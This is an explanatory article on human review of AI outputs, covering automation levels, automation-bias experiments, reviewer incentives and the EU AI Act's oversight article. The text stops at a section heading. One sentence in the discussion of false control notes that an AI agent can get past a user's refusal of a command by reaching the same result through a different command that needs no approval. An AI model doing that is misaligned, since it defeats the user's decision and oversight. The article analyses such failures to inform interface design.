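# Human oversight and approval of AI decision-support outputs in software interfaces

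## What it means to oversee and approve an AI output

Human oversight of AI means that people watch what an AI system produces and step in when it goes wrong. Hospitals, employers and software companies use it as a safeguard where a mistake could hurt someone, and European Union law requires it for AI systems classed as high-risk. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define it as a deliberate activity in which an organisation assigns people to monitor the system and intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law calls for it. They measure its effectiveness by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. By that measure, a person who clicks "approve" all day may satisfy a formal requirement without preventing any harm.

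### Two screens

In an emergency department, a radiologist opens a CT scan of a patient's head. An AI tool has analysed the images, and the display outlines one region in colour and suggests a diagnosis of acute haemorrhage with a probability of 87%. The radiologist can accept the finding, change it or dismiss it. Gaube and colleagues use a similar scenario, in which the risks are a missed bleed, a late diagnosis and an unnecessary medical intervention. The tool is *decision support*, which is software that gives a person a recommendation, score or draft and leaves the decision to that person.

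A programmer tells an AI system to clean up an old project. The system reads the files, works out a plan, and then stops to show a box with a command that would delete a folder, along with one button to allow it and one to refuse. This system is an *AI agent*, which carries out a task in several steps by using tools such as files, browsers or email. The box is an *approval prompt*, which makes the system wait until someone allows or refuses an action.

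The radiologist and the programmer are both *reviewers* because each checks an AI output or a proposed action and can accept, change or reject it. Rejecting or changing the AI's recommendation is an *override*. Their positions differ in ways that matter for design. If the radiologist wrongly accepts a finding, it goes into a report, and another clinician may question it before treatment starts, whereas the programmer's click deletes the folder. The radiologist could also have read the scan unaided, but people often give a task to an agent because they can't do it themselves or don't want to follow every step.

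Reviewers can err by accepting AI outputs that are wrong (*overreliance*) or rejecting ones that are right (*underreliance*). One cause of overreliance is *automation bias*, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of checking and judging for oneself. Experiments have long documented this tendency. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues note in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) that it is especially likely when a system performs well. When a tool is nearly always right, a busy reviewer can rationally choose to focus on other things.

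### Before, during or after

On both screens, a person decides before the consequence occurs. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues distinguish this from two other ways to arrange oversight in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, their record of a 2025 research seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany.

When a human is "in the loop", no output takes effect until that person approves it. When a human is "on the loop", the system acts by itself while the person monitors it and can stop or correct it. One seminar group considered a remote supervisor responsible for a fleet of driverless vehicles. The supervisor doesn't watch every car. Vehicles escalate critical situations, such as a choice of route, but make the decisions that cannot wait themselves. A person can also review an output afterwards, for instance because a rejected job applicant has contested it. In any of these arrangements, the reviewer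 may look at every output or only a sample.

Approval can prevent a harm, but it requires one human decision per output. Monitoring lets one person cover many outputs, but it depends on that person noticing trouble in time, and Gaube and colleagues point out that people are bad at watching passively for long periods. Later review comes too late for the first person harmed but, unlike the other arrangements, it lets the reviewer look at many cases together. A radiologist who signs off one scan at a time will probably never notice that the tool's accuracy has fallen over six months, or that it misses more bleeds in one group of patients than in another.

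For this reason, Gaube and colleagues want several layers of oversight at once. In their hospital example, a radiologist corrects the report for a single patient, a system designer watches for declining performance across many patients, and a compliance officer can order retraining based on patient reports. One person may fill more than one of these roles. For example, the radiologist who overrides a finding can also report the pattern to whoever maintains the tool.

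### Levels of automation

The question of how much a machine should do before a person has a say is older than current AI. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how people remotely control undersea vehicles, proposed a ten-level scale. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, gave it the form that most later writers use. In paraphrase, with the corresponding kind of oversight added:

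| Level | What the computer does | Kind of oversight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The person decides and acts alone |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | Decision support |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Decision support |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Decision support (the CT tool) |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Approval of each action (the agent's prompt) |
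| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Monitoring with power to intervene |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Review afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person on request | Review afterwards, if someone asks |
| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to inform the person | Review only if the computer reports |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | None |

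For an interface designer, the step from level 5 to level 6 matters most because it reverses the effect of doing nothing. If the reviewer is away, the action is blocked at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6. Two prompts with the same wording and buttons can therefore give very different protection, depending on what happens when the timer runs out.

A single level on the scale also doesn't show which parts of the work are automated. Parasuraman and colleagues split the work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each to a different degree. The CT tool automates much of the analysis and suggests a conclusion, but carries out nothing. The programmer's agent gathers the information, analyses it and chooses the command, then waits for a human before carrying it out. The two systems are only one level apart on the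 ten-level scale, at 4 and 5, but the programmer has taken part in far less of the thinking that led to the question on the screen.

More recent work classifies agents by the role the user plays. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) names five roles: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. It illustrates them with a hypothetical agent that researches the economic impact of generative AI, using the same model and tools in each case. An operator clicks a button to have the agent summarise a report. A collaborator edits the plan and takes over some of the tasks. A consultant answers questions about what the final document should contain, while an approver is asked only to confirm the casual bullet-pointed format the agent has already chosen. An observer has an activity log and an emergency off-switch.

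Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. This seems right, and it means that greater capability, a common excuse for dropping approval prompts, does not by itself require anyone to drop them. The idea is already used in risk management. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the five roles to rate agents that organisations build for themselves, traces the roles back to the 1978 scale, and calls for stricter governance as autonomy rises.

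All of these scales describe who has the authority to decide, but they don't account for how much time that person has for each decision. A radiologist with two hundred scans to review before noon is at level 4, the same level as a radiologist with ten.

### What a reviewer needs, and how an interface takes it away

Sterz and colleagues define effective oversight by its purpose, which they take to be reducing risk. In their account, a person can reliably avert a risk only if four conditions hold. The person must have causal power, meaning that some available action would avert the risk, and epistemic access, meaning enough knowledge of the situation to recognize the risk and know which action to take. The person also needs self-control, which is the ability to go through with that action, and fitting intentions, which means wanting to do so. The first three conditions make up a standard philosophical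 account of moral responsibility, so Sterz and colleagues summarize effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. Both Gaube and colleagues and the Dagstuhl group build on this work.

How fully each condition must be met depends on the job, and Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave this vague. Someone working beside a factory robot may need a stop button. For a tool that ranks university applicants, it may be enough that the reviewer can disregard the ranking and report a problem to the provider.

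Knowledge is the condition that interface designers think about most. Reviewers need to understand what the system is doing, what could go wrong, how they can intervene and what would happen if they did. A prompt that shows only the first line of a forty-line command prevents this understanding, as does a warning that leaves only a few seconds to react. Giving reviewers more information can also distort their understanding. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a judge who sees a high score for a defendant's risk of reoffending, anchors on it, and then pays selective attention to the facts that fit it.

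An interface can also appear to give reviewers power they don't have. Sterz and colleagues call this kind of false control a "pseudo-option", such as a stop button that doesn't work or a reviewer's decision that the workplace ignores by default. A working button can also fail if the reviewer has only a fraction of a second to override the system. An AI agent can get around a user's refusal of one command by reaching the same result with a different command that needs no approval. Gaube and colleagues warn more generally of an "illusion of human control", in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it.

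Self-control here means being able to choose a course of action and follow through, which takes attention. Sterz and colleagues observe that if overseeing a fleet of driverless vehicles is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander, the oversight is ineffective, even if the person is conscientious. An approval screen can have the same effect by showing a hundred harmless requests in a row that all look alike. Sterz and colleagues don't treat speed alone as a defect, and they count a worker who slams the stop button by reflex, milliseconds before a robot injures a colleague, as fully self-controlled.

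Designers also have some influence over the remaining condition, the reviewer's intentions. If accepting an output takes one click and overriding it means filing a report, a reviewer who suspects an error but can't quite explain why has a reason to let it pass. Targets that reward fast acceptance also encourage this, as do conflicting roles, such as when a manager must invite the best candidates to interview and also guard against unfairness in how the AI tool ranked them. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which connects the four conditions to research on what makes work motivating, concedes that designers may be unable to stop a reviewer with bad intentions, but argues that satisfying work makes good intentions more likely.

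The four conditions come from conceptual argument, and Sterz and colleagues say that linking specific design features to them will take considerable empirical research. Some of that research has begun. In a study of people overseeing drones, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice perceived a weaker causal link between themselves and a crash, and felt less knowledgeable, than participants who had one. The conditions may therefore not be independent, and removing someone's power may also weaken their understanding of the situation. These findings concern what people perceived, though, and people who feel well informed can still miss an error.

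### Counting both kinds of mistake

Even a well-placed reviewer can make the results worse. Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly ambitious aims for oversight: taking over when the AI fails, detecting its errors, and what they call synergy. In synergy, the person corrects wrong outputs and leaves right ones alone, so that in the best case the two together outperform either one. A hypothetical example with invented numbers shows why detecting errors is not enough.

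An AI tool handles 1,000 cases and gets 950 right. A reviewer checks all of them, corrects 20 of the 50 errors, and overrides 30 of the right answers.

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer overrides | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 920 | 30 | 950 |
| AI wrong | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Total | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

The reviewer corrected 20 of the AI's 50 errors but also overrode 30 right answers, so the final answer is right in 920 + 20 = 940 cases, compared with 950 without the reviewer. Most of the figures that a manager would naturally look at are still reassuring. The reviewer caught 20 errors, and the number of overrides matches the number of AI errors, which looks like perfect calibration even though 30 of the overrides were of right answers. An organisation that records only "errors caught" will miss those 30 cases.

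Let *a* be the share of cases the AI gets right, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of its right answers that the reviewer makes wrong. Accuracy after review is *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*c*, so review raises accuracy only when (1 − *a*)*c* is greater than *a* × *f*. If the AI is right 95% of the time, *c* must be more than 19 times *f*. This reviewer corrects 40% of errors and makes about 3.2% of right answers wrong, a ratio of less than 13, so review would lower accuracy.

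Suppose the same reviewer uses a weaker tool, one that is right in 800 of 1,000 cases. At the same rates, the reviewer corrects 80 errors and spoils about 25 right answers, so the number of correct answers rises from 800 to roughly 855. As AI systems improve, there are fewer errors to catch and more right answers to spoil, so a reviewer who once raised accuracy can start to lower it without getting any worse at the job. This calculation also favors the reviewer, because it assumes that every override of a wrong output is correct. With a dozen possible diagnoses, a reviewer may replace one wrong answer with another.

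The hospital shouldn't dismiss the radiologist on these figures alone, because accuracy counts all mistakes equally and some mistakes harm patients more than others. In the first example, the radiologist corrects 20 AI errors and wrongly overrides 30 correct answers, so review is still worthwhile if an uncorrected AI error does, on average, more than 1.5 times the harm of a wrong override. Most people would gladly accept that exchange if the 20 corrections were bleeds that the tool had missed and the 30 wrong overrides led only to a second scan, but not if the 30 were real bleeds that the radiologist dismissed.

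## Why reviewers accept wrong outputs

The hypothetical reviewer who corrected 40% of a tool's errors accepted the other 60%. Psychologists were studying why people accept such errors long before language models existed, often in aviation, where computers had begun to monitor instruments for pilots.

Reviewers who rely on a system's output can make two kinds of mistake. Following wrong advice is an *error of commission*. For example, a CT tool outlines a bleed that isn't there, and the radiologist reports one. Missing something because the system did not flag it is an *error of omission*, as when the tool leaves a scan unmarked and the radiologist overlooks a real bleed. An approval prompt gives the reviewer something to check, so the risk is mostly commission. If an AI agent skips a step it should have taken, no prompt appears, and the reviewer has to notice without one that the step is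 missing.

### The flight simulator

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had two groups fly a simulated aircraft, one with a computerised aid and one without, and counted each group's mistakes. *Automation*, Skitka's longer report for NASA, describes the set-up. Eighty undergraduates used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges. They pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their symbol passed a waypoint. Half of them had the aid, which announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters warned this half that the aid could miss events or give faulty advice, and told them that the gauges and the map were always accurate.

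The aid did not flag six of the 100 events. People who had the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, and people without it missed 0.18. On six other events, the aid made a recommendation that the instruments contradicted, and participants followed it 3.92 times on average. Only one participant never followed these recommendations, and 23% followed all six.

These students guessed that the aid announced about 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%. They underestimated the aid, so overreliance can't be explained simply by people thinking too highly of it.

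In the 1999 paper, Skitka found that people with the aid gave more correct responses across all 100 events than people without it, 88.67 against 83.68. The abstract reports that people without the aid outperformed those who had it, which is true of the events the aid got wrong. A manager who looked only at the total would have bought the aid, and that might have been the right decision.

*Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, reports a similar test on professional pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits, since results from undergraduates may not apply to pilots. Making the pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whether or not they had been made accountable, double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. However, this finding came from an after-the-fact analysis and may only show that careful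 pilots tend both to feel accountable and to check more. Pilots also tended to "remember" cues that had never appeared, so a reviewer's sincere recollection of having checked something is weak evidence that they checked it.

### What a recommendation does to the person reading it

Romeo and Conti (2025) update this literature for AI in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 experiments published between January 2015 and April 2025. Eleven of the experiments were in healthcare, and the 35 together had 19,774 participants. That total is less impressive than it looks, because one study of aircraft identification supplied 9,000 of the participants and several of the medical experiments had only a few dozen each.

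Romeo and Conti compare their findings with two older reviews, by Goddard and colleagues (2012) and Lyell and Coiera (2017). Goddard and colleagues identified a predisposition to trust as the strongest driver of automation bias. Workload, complexity and time pressure made it worse, while experience and confidence in one's own judgment gave some protection. Researchers disagree about whether automation bias is distinct from complacency, the failure to monitor a system closely enough. Parasuraman and Manzey argued in 2010 that the two overlap and share underlying mechanisms of attention and decision-making, and Romeo and Conti treat them as one.

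Reviewers stop searching for evidence when a recommendation already gives them an answer and checking it takes work. Lyell and Coiera give the most weight to the difficulty of checking. They argue that the harder it is to confirm a machine's output, the more likely people are to accept it unconfirmed, even when they have nothing else to do. In an experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, 93 people selected job candidates using an AI dashboard, and those who examined the recommendations more thoroughly decided more accurately. When the dashboard gave a single matching score instead of separate scores for education, skills and personality, people spent less time on its initial levels, but their decisions were no worse.

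Recommendations also anchor reviewers' judgment, as a risk score can anchor a judge's. Bond and colleagues asked 30 physicians to read electrocardiograms with an automated diagnosis that was wrong half the time. Incorrect diagnoses cut accuracy from 85% to 42% among cardiology fellows and from 86% to 27% among the other physicians. In a 2021 experiment by Gaube and colleagues, radiologists rated diagnostic advice as lower in quality when it carried an AI label, but still relied on it. Because of anchoring, it may matter whether reviewers form their own opinion before they see the recommendation.

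Then there is trust, which a tool earns by being right. Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category that the readers believed came from a new AI product. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a narrative review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes the design. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the tool's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The share of mammograms that each group rated correctly was as follows:

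| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a good deal, but even the best readers were wrong more than half the time. It helped only with errors of commission. Romeo and Conti note that inexperienced readers more often accepted a category that was too high, while errors of omission were about equally common in all three groups. Matzen and colleagues likewise found that people found it harder to notice a target the AI had missed than to spot its false alarms. Giving a tool to senior staff therefore seems a better defence against false alarms than against misses, which in this field can be cancers.

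Nourani and colleagues found that people who saw a system's strengths first relied on it more and made more errors, while those who saw its weaknesses first made fewer errors but underestimated the system. According to Duan and colleagues, people also carry trust from one AI system to the next, which they don't usually do with human colleagues. But in a study of 223 dermatologists, trust explained at most 24% of the variation in how much they relied on the AI, so other factors must account for most of it.

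In three of the 35 studies, researchers dispute that automation bias is the right description. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc studied decisions about teachers' contracts and found that people followed an algorithm selectively, when it agreed with their stereotypes. A low score was more likely to end the contract of a teacher with a Moroccan-sounding name than that of a teacher with a Dutch one. Police officers and mental health practitioners in other studies also accepted advice that matched what they already thought. Romeo and Conti reply that this can't explain why people follow wrong advice they say they distrust, as the radiologists did. That reply seems sound, but automation bias and selective acceptance can both occur. If they do, reviewers are most likely to accept wrong outputs that fit their prejudices.

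### A trial of physicians trained in AI

Training is the obvious remedy for accepting wrong outputs. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial of trained physicians that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan between June 20 and August 15, 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

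Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six short written cases. They could use ordinary diagnostic resources and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI released in 2024. Half of the physicians got the model's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes these errors as clinically significant and reports that about 70% of physicians in both groups consulted the model.

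Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group each came from. Under the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), answers earn points for up to three plausible diagnoses, the findings that support or oppose them, the choice of a top diagnosis, and up to three sensible next steps.

| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
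|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages probably understate the harm from wrong recommendations, because they include the three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the planted errors lowered scores only on the cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about twice the average, or 28 points on the main score. About three in ten physicians never consulted the model, so the effect on those who did was presumably larger still.

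However, the trial can't show whether the training helped, because all the physicians received it. Untrained physicians might have done even worse. Everyone also had access to the model, so the 14-point difference combines the harm of bad advice with the loss of the good advice that the other group received. Planting errors in half the cases also made the tool much worse than any a hospital would knowingly install. The model's age is less of a concern, because the researchers inserted the errors themselves.

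In an earlier trial by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians working without AI diagnosed correctly 73.0% of the time, Physician's Weekly reported. A standard AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and a systematically biased one lowered it by 11.3. Bad advice can therefore reduce clinicians' accuracy by more than ordinary advice improves it.

### Doctors who could see that the AI was wrong

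In those trials, doctors had to look for the error themselves. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested what happens when doctors are shown the contrary evidence. In their first experiment, 105 doctors each saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. Each patient had a label, attributed to an AI system, that gave their sensitivity to a new drug as high or low. The doctor chose whether to give the drug, and the screen then showed whether the patient had recovered.

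The labels were worthless, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. Yet the doctors gave it to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and only 56% of the others. On average, that left about 13 of the 30 "lowly sensitive" patients untreated, which meant six or seven fewer recoveries. The doctors later rated the drug from 0 to 100. The right answer was 50 for both groups, but they gave it 69.5 for the first and 51 for the second. They overrated the drug where the AI had led them to expect success, even though they were almost exactly right about the patients they had undertreated.

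The second experiment used 118 other doctors and a drug that did nothing. 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The right rating was now zero, but the two groups of doctors gave 67.6 and 47.2. Much of this error had little to do with the AI, since people tend to credit a treatment when most patients get better. The label seems to account for the 20-point gap.

Vinas and colleagues suggest that such a belief can sustain itself because someone who follows the label treats one group more than the other, and so collects unbalanced evidence. In the second experiment, doctors had to compare treated with untreated patients to learn that the drug was useless, but on average they left only six or seven of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated. Similarly, a radiologist who looks closely only at the scans a tool has flagged will rarely find out what the tool misses.

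It is less clear that AI is the cause. An earlier version of the experiment, with internet volunteers and labels that the researchers did not present as AI-based, produced the same pattern. In the new experiment, the doctors' attitudes to AI and their ratings of its reliability did not predict how they used the drug. People may just defer to official-looking categories. Vinas and colleagues concede that deferring could be reasonable for doctors who face an unknown disease and have been taught to follow established protocols.

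### The case that light checking is sensible

That concession suggests a different reading of all this evidence, in which reviewers who check lightly are using their time well. Economists call the general idea *rational inattention*. People weigh the benefit of better information against the effort of getting it, and sometimes the best choice is to stay partly ignorant. In the standard version, as *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) explains, that effort depends on how much the information reduces a person's uncertainty.

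Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, work this out for an employee who can hand a task to an AI system and then choose how hard to check the result. If the employee finds an error, the employee redoes the task by hand. The net gain from checking is

(1 − *p*ₐ) × [(*b* + *ℓ*) × *p*_w − *C*_w] × *φ*(*s*) − *C*_v(*s*)

Here *p*ₐ is the chance that the AI gets the task right, and *p*_w is the chance that the employee would. The employee gains *b* from a success and loses *ℓ* from a failure, and doing the task by hand costs *C*_w. Checking with effort *s* catches a share *φ*(*s*) of the AI's errors and costs *C*_v(*s*).

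The important term is the first one, 1 − *p*ₐ. It shrinks as the AI improves, and the benefit of checking shrinks with it, but each unit of effort still reduces the employee's payoff by the same amount. Huang and colleagues supply illustrative values: *b* is 8, *ℓ* is 6, *p*_w is 0.75 and each unit of checking reduces the payoff by 1. Suppose also that the employee works at middling speed, so that *C*_w is 2.5, and that *φ*(*s*) = 1 − 1/(1 + 2*s*). If the AI is right 65% of the time, the employee does best to spend 0.68 units of effort, which catches 58% of its errors. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the employee does best not to check, because the first bit of effort would bring benefits at a rate of only 0.05 × 8 × 2 = 0.8 per unit, which is less than the reduction of 1. An employee with no bias would therefore approve every output, including the wrong ones.

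The institution may want a different amount of checking. In the same illustration, it gains 14 from a success and loses 12 from a failure, but bears only 30% of the employee's effort. With those values, the formula has the institution preferring that the employee spend 0.75 units on checking the 95% tool, enough to catch 60% of its errors. Lecturing the employee about automation bias won't close this gap. Making checking easier or raising the employee's personal stakes might, although Huang and colleagues warn that changing incentives, or improving the AI, can sometimes leave the institution worse off.

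Rational inattention doesn't always predict that people will work less when a machine helps them. Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt (2024), in *Human and Machine*, modelled a decision-maker with limited attention who also receives a machine's assessment. According to a summary by ESMT Berlin (2023), the business school where two of the three work, the machine's input always improves accuracy but can often lead people to put in more mental effort. The theory therefore doesn't by itself justify a reviewer relaxing whenever a tool is switched on, regardless of the tool or the case.

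A sensible reviewer, unlike a biased one, should check more when mistakes are more serious. Experiments show little sign of this. Romeo and Conti conclude that risk is not a significant factor, and Kupfer and colleagues found that stressing people's responsibility did not make them check harder. But the stakes in a laboratory are mostly pretend, so these results are only weak evidence against the view that reviewers are sensible. A sensible reviewer should also check more after learning that the tool makes mistakes, and people whom Kupfer and colleagues had told about possible AI errors did put more effort into verification.

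The rational account faces a harder test when reviewers can use contrary evidence with almost no effort. The students in the flight simulator believed that the aid gave correct advice about 82% of the time and knew that the instruments were always right. They therefore had good reason to glance at the gauges, yet they followed the aid in about two thirds of the conflicts. They also had a joystick to attend to, so the rational account may explain some of this behavior. That explanation doesn't fit the doctors in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, because the recoveries appeared on the screen whether they wanted to see them or not. Deference to a protocol could explain whom they treated, but not why they afterwards misjudged how well the drug had worked.

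A better experiment would vary the tool's accuracy, the stakes and the effort of checking separately, give people enough time to learn how accurate the tool is, and record both what they believe about it and how often they use its output unchecked. Someone who rightly believes that a tool is 99% accurate may be reasonable to check it rarely, but someone who thinks it is 80% accurate and doesn't check even when a glance would be enough is probably biased. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026), a simulation study, already separates belief from behaviour, and treats checking as an action that takes effort and that a whole population can abandon as people copy their peers.

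On present evidence, some reviewers accept wrong outputs without checking them, while others check and still go along with the machine. Rational inattention is a good explanation of why busy reviewers don't check, but a poor one of why others defer after checking. Designers need to know which kind of reviewer they have, because making evidence easier to reach should help those who don't look at it but may do little for those who already have it and discount it.

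### Rejecting right answers

Underreliance also does damage, so reviewers should not simply be more suspicious. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes underreliance as understudied and potentially as harmful as overreliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, lists several reasons people reject good advice, including confidence in their own ability to decide and a belief that the system is inferior, which researchers call *algorithm aversion*. Medical Economics, a trade magazine for physicians, reports that roughly 75% of studies on the subject find such aversion and that it is strongest among highly trained experts.

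There are signs, even in studies of overreliance, that reviewers also reject correct outputs. The radiologists in Dratsch's study rated about one mammogram in five wrongly even when the AI's suggestion was correct. The rate at which reviewers agree with an AI is a poor measure of their judgment, because someone who approves everything from an accurate system will be right nearly every time without having judged anything.

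In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose vignettes with or without access to a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports a median score of 76% with the model and 74% without, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model working alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. The scores don't show whether physicians with access rejected the model's good answers or never got them from it. Only rejecting them would be underreliance in the strict sense.

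In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*) better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever was better on its own, the person or the AI. The losses came in decision tasks, where people choose among fixed options, as most reviewers do. In creation tasks such as writing, the combination slightly outperformed the better of the two, but the difference was not statistically significant.

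The result depended heavily on who was stronger. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46), and where the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one set of experiments that used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
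|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

A hotel review is either fake or genuine, so rejecting a wrong answer from the AI always gives the right one. For accuracy to drop from 73% to 69%, people must have rejected four more right answers than wrong ones per hundred reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at knowing when to overrule it. If so, the hotel group had no reliable way to tell right answers from wrong ones, and asking them to be more sceptical would probably have made them reject more right answers, while asking them to be more trusting would have made them accept more wrong ones.

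Most of those experiments predate the wide use of generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find, screen and analyse the studies. Their October 2026 release covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, with almost no overlap with the earlier set. Again, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from only the 171 results from experiments that also tested the AI alone, and people checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage.

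These are averages over the outcomes that experimenters chose to measure, and they can't show whether reviewers catch the rare errors that do the most harm. Dividing the work might improve ordinary accuracy, though. In the 2026 analysis, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of the task, but this is only a correlation across very different studies. A reviewer who judges the whole of a finished output doesn't divide the work with the AI in this way.

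## What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, explicitly mentions automation bias. A *provider*, the party that develops a high-risk AI system, must design it so that reviewers can stay aware of the bias. A *deployer*, the party that uses the system under its own authority, must assign competent people to do the reviewing. An older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), restricts important decisions that a computer makes alone. This restriction doesn't apply when a human reviewer is really involved in the decision, but human review doesn't change a system's high-risk status under the AI Act.

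The law firm Arthur Cox draws that last point from the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026. Human involvement doesn't affect the classification because it can't change a system's purpose or the area in which people use it. The classification relies on two annexes to the Act. Annex III lists uses such as ranking job applicants, scoring credit and assessing claims for public benefits. Annex I lists product laws, including the one on medical devices, which would normally cover a CT tool that flags bleeds. An agent built to filter job applications would be high-risk, but one that tidies up a programmer's files probably isn't, so Article 14 doesn't oblige its maker to include an approval prompt.

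### Article 14, clause by clause

The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the article as it stood on 27 July 2026. Paragraph 1 requires the system to be designed, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools", so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider must therefore get the interface right as well as the model.

The Act doesn't define "effectively", but under paragraph 2 oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both when people use the system as intended and when they misuse it in reasonably foreseeable ways. This is close to the definition by Sterz and colleagues, who also judge oversight by whether it reduces risk. A radiologist who accepts every finding without looking is arguably misusing the tool, and after decades of experiments, providers should be able to foresee this.

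Under paragraph 3, the measures depend on the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The paragraph doesn't require a human to approve each output, so monitoring or later review may be enough in some settings. The provider can build a measure into the system, identify one for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the maker of the CT tool might add a button for dismissing a finding and tell hospitals to have a second radiologist reread a sample of the scans the tool left unmarked.

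Paragraph 4 lists what reviewers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The right-hand column below suggests features for the CT tool, since the Act leaves that choice open.

| Clause | The reviewer must be able to | Possible feature of the CT tool |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions | A notice that it often misses small bleeds, and a monthly chart of its known misses |
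| (b) | Remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on it | Practice cases with planted errors, followed by the reader's own results |
| (c) | Interpret its output correctly | A line explaining how many findings with a score of 87% proved to be real bleeds |
| (d) | Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | A report form that works without the tool, and dismissal in one click |
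| (e) | Intervene, or stop it so that it halts in a safe state | A switch that returns every scan to the ordinary reading queue |

Clause (b) requires the system to enable people to remain aware of automation bias, but it does not require them to resist it. Awareness may not be enough, since the students in the flight simulator followed wrong advice even though the experimenters had warned them that the aid could be wrong.

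Clause (d) covers disregarding an output, overriding it with another decision, and reversing it after it has taken effect. An interface can offer reversal only where the effect can be undone. If an agent has deleted a folder that had no backup, a "reverse" button is what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option, and the reviewer needed a chance to refuse the deletion beforehand. The "safe state" in clause (e) can also be hard to reach, because an agent that stops halfway through moving a hospital's records may leave them in worse order than if it had finished.

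Paragraph 5 adds a rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

The word "separately" matters because a second reviewer who simply follows the first adds little protection against false matches. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each reviewer wrongly confirms 20% of false matches. If the two judge independently, only 4% will get past both. If the second sees the first one's answer and goes along with it, the figure stays close to 20%. Independent checking also rejects more true matches. If each reviewer rejects 10% of them, only 81% will be confirmed by both.

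The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. This exception is large because police and border forces are among the most likely users of these systems.

### What the deployer must do

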